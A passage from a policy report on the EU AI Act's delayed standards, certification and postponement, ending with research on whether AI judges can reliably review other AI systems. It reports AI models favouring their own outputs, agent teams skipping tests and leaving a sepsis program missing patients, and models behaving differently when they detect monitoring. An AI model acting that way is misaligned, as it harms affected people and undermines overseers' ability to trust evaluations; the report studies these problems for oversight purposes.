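The tenth area is robustness, which does not appear in the title of any draft on the list.

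The provider of the hiring tool can now benefit from a presumption that its procedures are in order, but not that the tool is accurate or that recruiters can oversee it. Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do, but without a standard, the provider decides how to demonstrate this. It might add an override button and a page of warnings. A demanding standard could instead require a trial that measures how many planted errors recruiters correct. A weak standard could be worse than none, because authorities would have to presume that oversight that met it was adequate, even if recruiters missed most of the errors.

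The logging draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late, according to iTeh Standards' entry for *prEN 18229-1*. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that a related international standard had reached its final draft by June, but neither text was finished. Providers that design their logs now may have to change them later, and auditors may find that two hiring tools recorded different facts about the same kind of decision.

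EN 18286 was out for public comment by mid-November 2025 and gave a presumption of conformity about 11 months later. If the other standards take as long, the logging standard would be ready around the end of April 2027. Any draft that goes out for comment after early January 2027 would not be ready by 2 December 2027, when the rules for listed uses take effect. Even a standard ready on that day would leave providers no time to apply it before the rules took effect.

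The standards organisations have repeatedly missed their deadlines. A presentation from the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the original date for all the standards and August 2026 as the next. It describes the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue standards" at a committee meeting in November 2025.

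To save time, the organisations adopted a fast track, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If the response to the public comment stage is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. A provider could then gain a presumption of conformity by following a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

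The speed also makes it harder for outsiders to follow decisions that are partly political, such as how much bias to tolerate. A non-governmental organisation complained to the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that the inquiry ended on 25 November with no finding of maladministration. Anjinho still asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

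### The postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
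| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

According to the regulation's preamble, the rules were delayed mainly because the standards and guidance were late and national authorities were set up late. The preamble argues that keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are still unfinished.

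The last row of the table matters most for the housing-benefit agency. The Act exempts systems that were on the market before the rules apply, as long as their design does not change significantly. Older systems for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but those for private companies can keep it indefinitely. The exemption also covers later copies, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of its hiring tool on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same model to other employers without ever doing the assessment. The 16-month postponement of the rules gave providers more time to put exempt systems on the market.

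### Designating the notified bodies

Each EU country needs an authority that designates and supervises notified bodies, and at least one that polices the market. Governments were supposed to have them in place by 2 August 2025. The 2026 regulation confirms that some governments missed the deadline but does not give a number.

Regulation 2026/1744 tries to speed up designation in several ways:

- A certifier can submit one application for the AI Act and a product law together, if the product law provides for a joint procedure.
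- A certifier that works under several product laws has to apply only once for the AI Act, and can reuse documents from its earlier designations.
- Notified bodies for regulated products can already assess AI in those products, provided that an authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
- A list of codes defines what each body may assess. It has 11 codes for types of product, three for biometrics and eight for technologies, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

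The codes should stop a body that knows only image analysis from certifying a language model. A total count of notified bodies will also be misleading, because even twenty bodies would not help a maker of emotion-recognition software if none had the code for it.

A body that applies on the last day, in January 2028, will have just over six months before the rules for products take effect. According to the preamble, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end at about the same time as the application deadline. Unless authorities process applications quickly, some bodies could still be waiting for designation when manufacturers need them.

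The certifiers who already offer ISO/IEC 42001 cannot simply move into this work, because they are accredited to audit management systems. Jacobs and colleagues point out that this accreditation alone does not show competence to assess a technical system. For outside assessment under the AI Act, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer the standard for certifying products. A large certification firm may hold both accreditations, but it still needs people who can test a model.

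If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office takes charge of any outside assessment. The Office must entrust the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The company still pays, but the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. This partly answers the objection that auditors are lenient with clients who choose them.

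### What product procedures miss

Jacobs and colleagues doubt that procedures designed for physical products suit AI. They first criticize the rule that AI in a product counts as high-risk only if product law already requires an outside assessment. Legislators mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind, so adding AI to a product can make it more dangerous without moving it into a higher class.

The clearest example Jacobs and colleagues give is custom-made medical devices. Medical device law exempts most of these, even some in the highest risk class, from outside assessment by a notified body. Errors in custom-made software that informs a treatment decision could kill a patient. But because no notified body has to assess this software, the AI Act does not treat it as high-risk, and the Act's requirements on data, logging and human oversight do not apply. Jacobs and colleagues think this was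 probably an accident and want the EU to fix it urgently.

They also argue that many product procedures are designed to check the wrong thing. An assessor can examine one gas boiler and then check that the others match it, because identical boilers behave alike. But an AI system may behave unpredictably in cases nobody tested, or become more biased as it learns from its users. A single inspection of such a system is inconclusive, so the assessor also has to examine how the company deals with unexpected behaviour, and keep checking after the system is in use.

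The EU has since addressed much of this second objection. When Jacobs and colleagues wrote their article, the Commission had proposed adding a quality-system assessment for AI in products but dropping the technical checks that the Act already required. They warned that a notified body could then approve a company's procedures without testing its AI. The final regulation requires the quality-system assessment and regular surveillance, and keeps the technical checks.

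The classification problem and the weakness in the route for hiring tools both remain. A provider that assesses itself has to examine its quality system only once, and no outsider later checks whether it follows its own procedures. Jacobs and colleagues say machinery law partly solves this, because it requires outside assessment of safety components that learn. But the 2026 regulation has moved machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary route, and the Commission now has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

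### The medical device precedent

The EU has already had to postpone certification deadlines for medical devices because the certifiers were not ready. Stricter rules adopted in 2017 required these certifiers, called notified bodies, to qualify again and manufacturers to get new certificates for devices already on sale. The rules took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, and the last of the old certificates were due to expire in May 2024. There were too few notified bodies to issue the new certificates in time, and hospitals risked losing devices they relied on. In March 2023 the EU extended the transition to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

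The precedent supports those who expect a shortage of certifiers, but the EU handled the two delays differently. To get the extension, a device manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by September. Notified bodies could therefore see how much work was coming. AI providers have not had to do anything in return for their extra time, so nobody knows how long the queue will be.

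The devices had also passed an earlier assessment, and authorities kept supervising them, so the extension kept an older safeguard in place for longer. Most hiring and credit tools have never needed a certificate, and the delay for them leaves a gap that data protection and discrimination laws only partly fill.

The two timetables also overlap. The transition for medical devices ends in two stages, in December 2027 and December 2028, and the AI Act's date for products falls between them. A notified body with a few people who understand both medicine and machine learning will need them for both jobs at once.

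### For and against the delay

Without standards, a provider could spend heavily on compliance and later learn that authorities expected something else. A large company can afford to redo the work, but a small one may not. Some providers of biometric systems would have needed to hire a notified body, and if none had been available, they would have had to stop selling new systems. Some authorities did not yet exist, so they could not have enforced the rules. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time.

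These arguments are strongest for biometrics and products. A provider of hiring or benefits software does not need a notified body, so the shortage of certifiers gives it no reason to wait. It still lacks standards to follow, but the standards are voluntary, and the Act's requirements have been public since July 2024. A company that has tested its tool for bias and kept good records has done much of the work of complying, whatever the standards end up requiring.

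The delay also covers duties that need no standard, such as the deployer's duties under Article 26 to assign competent overseers and notify the people affected. An employer can write such a notice in an afternoon. The EU could have applied these duties in August 2026 and postponed only the technical requirements, just as it kept that date for the duty to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. Postponing the technical requirements was reasonable, but a further 16-month delay in telling applicants that software has ranked them is much harder to justify.

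Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the postponement from the other side. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", delaying the rules without fixing the problem. People who want stricter rules can partly agree, because the extra months will help only if somebody uses them to finish the standards and designate the certifiers.

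### When an assessed system changes

A provider that makes a "substantial modification" to an assessed system must repeat the assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If the hiring company started selling its ranking tool for deciding which employees to dismiss, the tool would need a new assessment.

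Providers of systems that keep learning can describe future changes in advance in their technical documentation, and changes that stay within that description do not count as substantial. The hiring company could document that it will retrain the model every month on new data and release each version only if it passes certain tests for accuracy and bias. This is sensible, since a full assessment every month would be impossible. But the provider writes the description, chooses the tests and judges its own results. For the lung-scan software, a notified body would at least examine the plan.

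The arrangement would be especially important for a product like the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each hospital can train on its own patients' data. The manufacturer would have to specify beforehand how local training works and what results are acceptable. A hospital that went beyond those specifications could become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The same could happen to a council that turned a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets housing benefit.

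Regulation 2026/1744 strengthens the position of institutions that become providers in this way. The original provider must give them enough documentation to assess compliance, tell them about known limits and failures, and allow technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and many sellers of general-purpose tools will probably do so in their terms.

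When a system drifts, the provider has not changed anything, so drift does not trigger a new assessment and only monitoring will reveal it. A notified body's certificate is valid for up to five years for products and four for listed uses, but even this is weak evidence of accuracy in its final year unless the surveillance audits include fresh tests.

The exemption for older systems gives providers a reason not to improve them. A provider that redesigns its hiring tool to remove a bias may lose the exemption and have to do a full assessment, while a competitor that leaves the bias in its tool keeps the exemption. It is also unclear how authorities will treat routine retraining. An older tool never went through a first assessment, so there is no agreed list of planned changes to compare the retraining with.

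### Signs to look for by late 2027

The 2026 regulation sets several deadlines that fall before the high-risk rules take effect and will give early evidence of whether the EU is on schedule. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law by 1 August 2027, and a template for plans to monitor systems after sale by 2 September 2027. If it misses both, providers will have reason to doubt the December date as well.

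Other signs would show whether the assessments are likely to mean anything:

- **Standards.** By about June 2027, the Official Journal should list standards for human oversight, logging, risk management and data. That would leave providers roughly six months to apply them. The standard for human oversight should require evidence that overseers catch errors, not just that they have a button to press.
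- **Notified bodies.** There should be several for each biometrics code and for medical devices, with waiting times of months and not years. They should also sometimes refuse a certificate or demand changes. A body that approved every system would give little assurance.
- **Older systems.** A rush of first sales in autumn 2027 would suggest that providers were using the exemption to avoid assessment. Authorities could ask providers how many of their products they regard as exempt.
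- **Another postponement.** The EU extended the medical device transition 14 months before the old certificates ran out. A similar proposal for AI in 2027 would mean that the first delay had not solved the problem, and it would penalise the companies that had prepared on time.

For hiring, credit and benefits tools, the work of the market surveillance authorities matters more than any of these, because nobody else outside the provider has to check its assessment. By late 2027, each authority should be able to name the people who will read technical documentation and say how many self-assessed systems they will examine in 2028. It should choose some of those systems at random instead of waiting for complaints.

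## Whether one AI system can be trusted to check another

A market surveillance authority with a few staff and hundreds of self-assessed systems to oversee will be tempted to have AI read the files first, as will any agency that cannot hire enough caseworkers. Automated review solves the staffing problem only if the reviewing system makes few mistakes and those mistakes differ from those of the system it checks.

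Suppose the housing-benefit tool makes 1,000 wrong recommendations, and the agency has two AI reviewers check them. Each reviewer misses 100, or 10%. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 90 of the 100 errors the first one missed, and 10 get through, or 1% of the original 1,000. If the second reviewer misses at least half of the errors the first one missed, at least 50 get through, or 5%.

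Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. When both miss rates are 10%, this simplifies to 1% + 9% × ρ.

| Correlation between the two reviewers' misses | Errors that both miss, out of 1,000 |
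|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 10 |
| 0.25 | About 33 |
| 0.40 | 46 |
| 0.44 | About 50 |
| 1 (identical) | 100 |

It matters just as much whether the tool and its reviewer make the same mistakes. If the tool misreads a lease because of its unusual layout, a reviewer that misreads it the same way will approve the result. The agency therefore needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong about the claims that the tool gets wrong. That error rate could be far higher than the reviewer's error rate on ordinary claims.

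### How accurately AI judges grade other models' work

AI judges do best when they have the correct answer or narrow criteria. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models grade 600 AI-written answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. On average, the models graded 96.5% of the 600 correctly. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), an AI judge sorted AI replies to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time.

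A benefits agency rarely has the correct answer to give the AI judge. Judges with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of mistakes. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff switched models, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer changed by up to 56 percentage points. An agency that replaced its judge with an equally accurate one could start letting many more errors through.

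High agreement is even less informative when most of the work is right. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested AI judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a benefits tool were right 95% of the time, a judge with those rates would assess about 92% of claims correctly but miss three-quarters of the errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in models that check test questions. The best model found bad questions about as well as one human judge, but not as well as three.

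*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports the most useful test for an agency. Ghafouri took correct runs by AI agents in a simulated hospital record system and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose, the wrong patient or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then judged the correct and faulty versions separately.

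Testing a judge on both faulty and correct versions matters because a judge that flags everything catches every error. In Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged the correct versions just as often, so it had not detected the faults.

Ghafouri's judges also failed when they saw only the final answer, flagging more than half of the correct runs. When they could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the hospital data it had received, they wrongly flagged about 6% of correct runs, and individual judges caught between 71% and 96% of the errors. They had the most trouble when an agent misreported a value from the patient's record, and a majority of the judges caught only 35% of those errors. In nine of 40 mistaken approvals that Ghafouri examined, the judge noted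 the contradiction in its explanation but still called the run safe.

Even a good judge produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. Frontier models might do better than these open-weight ones, but real claims may be messier than short simulated tasks.

Results varied even more on real documents from a German university hospital. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six open-weight models found errors in letters to cancer patients. Depending on the model and its instructions, they caught between 13% and 90% of the clinically harmful errors. The combination that caught the most also agreed least with the experts overall, which suggests it raised many false alarms.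 AI reviewers therefore need local evaluation too.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models will not necessarily be more independent reviewers.

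Models' errors overlap in more specialised work too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

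Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people, and calculated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors)

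With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

People also disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable. But Kohli found a similar overlap in errors on a task with fixed right answers. By a rough estimate, panels of ten people were equivalent to four to six independent votes, so human reviewers share mistakes too, though less than the models did.

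Buying an AI tool and its reviewer from different suppliers has only a small measured benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using the models' internal activity to determine which statements they accepted as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the internal activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The accuracy of the individual models mattered at least as much, so an agency should not choose a much less accurate reviewer just because it comes from a different supplier.

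A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, more specialised kind of judge. On a set of health questions, the language models repeated 56% of the specialised judge's wrong verdicts, about twice as many as expected by chance.

### Whether models favour their own kind

Besides making the same mistakes as the system it checks, an AI reviewer may prefer text that resembles its own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgments from four families of older open-weight models. No model judged its own answers, but each family's answers still got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. The order of the answers had a larger effect, since swapping two answers changed the winner in 55% of cases.

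Not all models favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for answer quality and found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own. Weaker Claude models hardly did, and one small Llama model marked its own answers down.

Some AI judges also favour machine-written text over human work. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), language models that screen job applicants prefer résumés they wrote themselves to equivalent ones written by people. In the German hospital study, all six models leaned towards machine-written discharge summaries in cases where swapping the order of two summaries changed their verdict. If some caseworkers draft their notes with AI, a reviewing model could pass those notes more readily than ones their colleagues wrote themselves, whatever the facts of the claim. The agency could check for this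 by having the model review an AI-drafted and a human-written version of the same note.

### AI help for human judges

AI could help a human reviewer judge another system's answer instead of replacing the reviewer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple forms of such help on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants in both of their studies knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

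In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to the AI. They were right 71% of the time and would have done better by always accepting its answer. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did help on the questions where the AI was wrong.

In the second study, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI. Those with the list got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who had only a web search also averaged 73%, though that group was too small for a firm comparison.

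Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, seems to have undermined participants' online research. Afterwards, they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. They may have found support for one of the AI's claims and taken it as support for its conclusion. Experts also thought only about 40% of the suggested checks were likely to help.

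The AI models in these studies are now old. Better models might suggest better checks, but they might also give more persuasive wrong answers. The results favour showing a caseworker the arguments for and against stopping a payment, instead of a recommendation followed by reasons to believe it.

### Agents that check one another

Companies increasingly give large tasks to teams of AI agents, which could check each other's work as they go. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared such teams with single agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

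Each team had a project manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and at most five for the two oldest or weakest. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. An auditor therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

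Diffusion of responsibility appears to be the main cause in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts, so this explanation depends partly on an AI judge.

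Mutual critique did not reliably help. The researchers had separate reviewers, fellow coders or the project manager review the work, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models a little. Naming one coder safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any part of it, worked much better in the sepsis task, though not equally well for every model. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager. It brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents and did nearly as well on the news task for every model but one.

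The safety lead was another AI agent, so the experiment did not test a human in that role. It suggests that adding reviewers achieves little if each is responsible for only one part. In the housing-benefit agency, one AI might read the lease, another calculate the payment and a third write the letter. Each could pass its own check without anyone checking whether the claimant got the right amount.

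### Keeping the reviewer answerable to people

An agency that uses an AI reviewer needs to audit the reviewer's decisions. Caseworkers should recheck a random sample, including claims the reviewer approved. They should decide each claim before they see the AI's verdict, given what happened to Recchia's participants. Some newer models behave differently when they detect testing or monitoring, so an auditor should treat good results in a recognisable test as weaker evidence than good results in a sample of ordinary decisions.

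The sample also lets the agency correct the reviewer's figures, using a method from 1978 that Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, apply to AI judges:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the reviewer flags 3% of decisions, and the sample shows that it catches 40% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. The true error rate is then about 5.1%, so a manager who relied on the 3% figure would underestimate it. *Beyond Consensus* used a different statistical correction, also based on a small human-labelled sample, and reduced the largest error in its estimates to 1.2%.

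Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of opposite statements, such as "the declared rent is higher than the rent in the lease" and "the declared rent is not higher". If both models accept both statements, both must be wrong about one of them. The check takes little effort, but it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

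Using different suppliers is still sensible, since a company has an interest in its reviewer finding few faults in its own tool. But the agency should ask which model each product runs on. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Combining different kinds of checks probably helps more. In Ghafouri's experiment, a program that applied fixed rules caught 71% of the errors and a majority of the AI judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The program caught every skipped laboratory test, and the judges caught the wrong medical codes that the program had no rule for. Both still missed some misreported values, so people would have to check those.

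Finally, somebody must be able to act on what the reviewer finds. Zhang and colleagues studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In 220 test conversations, its built-in judge noted a suspected fault 125 times. None of these notes blocked anything, because the developers had connected the blocking mechanism only to crashes and a few fixed checks. In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the mechanism stopped none of them.

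The housing-benefit agency should therefore name one person who receives the reviewer's serious alerts, can stop the tool without asking permission, and must explain in writing any decision to keep it running. That person should not also be responsible for clearing the backlog. They should also see the results of the sample audits and be able to suspend the AI reviewer. If they did, caseworkers would take over its checks or the tool would stop too.

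### The measurement that would settle it

Most of the studies above measured how accurate AI judges are or how much their errors overlap, mostly on test questions. To decide whether AI can replace some human review, an agency needs to know what share of a tool's errors each possible combination of reviewers would miss in the agency's own work.

Ghafouri's method could be adapted for this. Several agencies that use the same benefits tool could collect 400 of the tool's wrong recommendations, along with corrected versions of the same claims. Some should be real errors that caseworkers found by deciding randomly chosen claims from scratch, because planted errors may be easier to spot. Real errors are rare, so the agencies would have to share the work.

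Every claim would then go separately to the AI reviewer, a second AI reviewer from another supplier, a rule-based program, and caseworkers without AI help. The researchers would record who missed each error and count false alarms on the corrected versions. Two AI reviewers that each missed 10% of the 400 errors would both miss about four of the same errors if their misses were unrelated, and at least 20 if at least half of their misses were the same. A test of this size could distinguish between those results.

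The agencies should compare the combinations at equal cost, including the time caseworkers spend on false alarms. If two AI reviewers and a rule-based program let through fewer errors than caseworkers hired for the same money, there would be a strong case for automated review of that tool. If the AI reviewers missed most of the errors that the tool's design made likely, buying more of them would not help, and the agency would have to hire people or use the tool for fewer decisions. The agencies should repeat the test when the model behind either reviewer changes or the tool has a major update.
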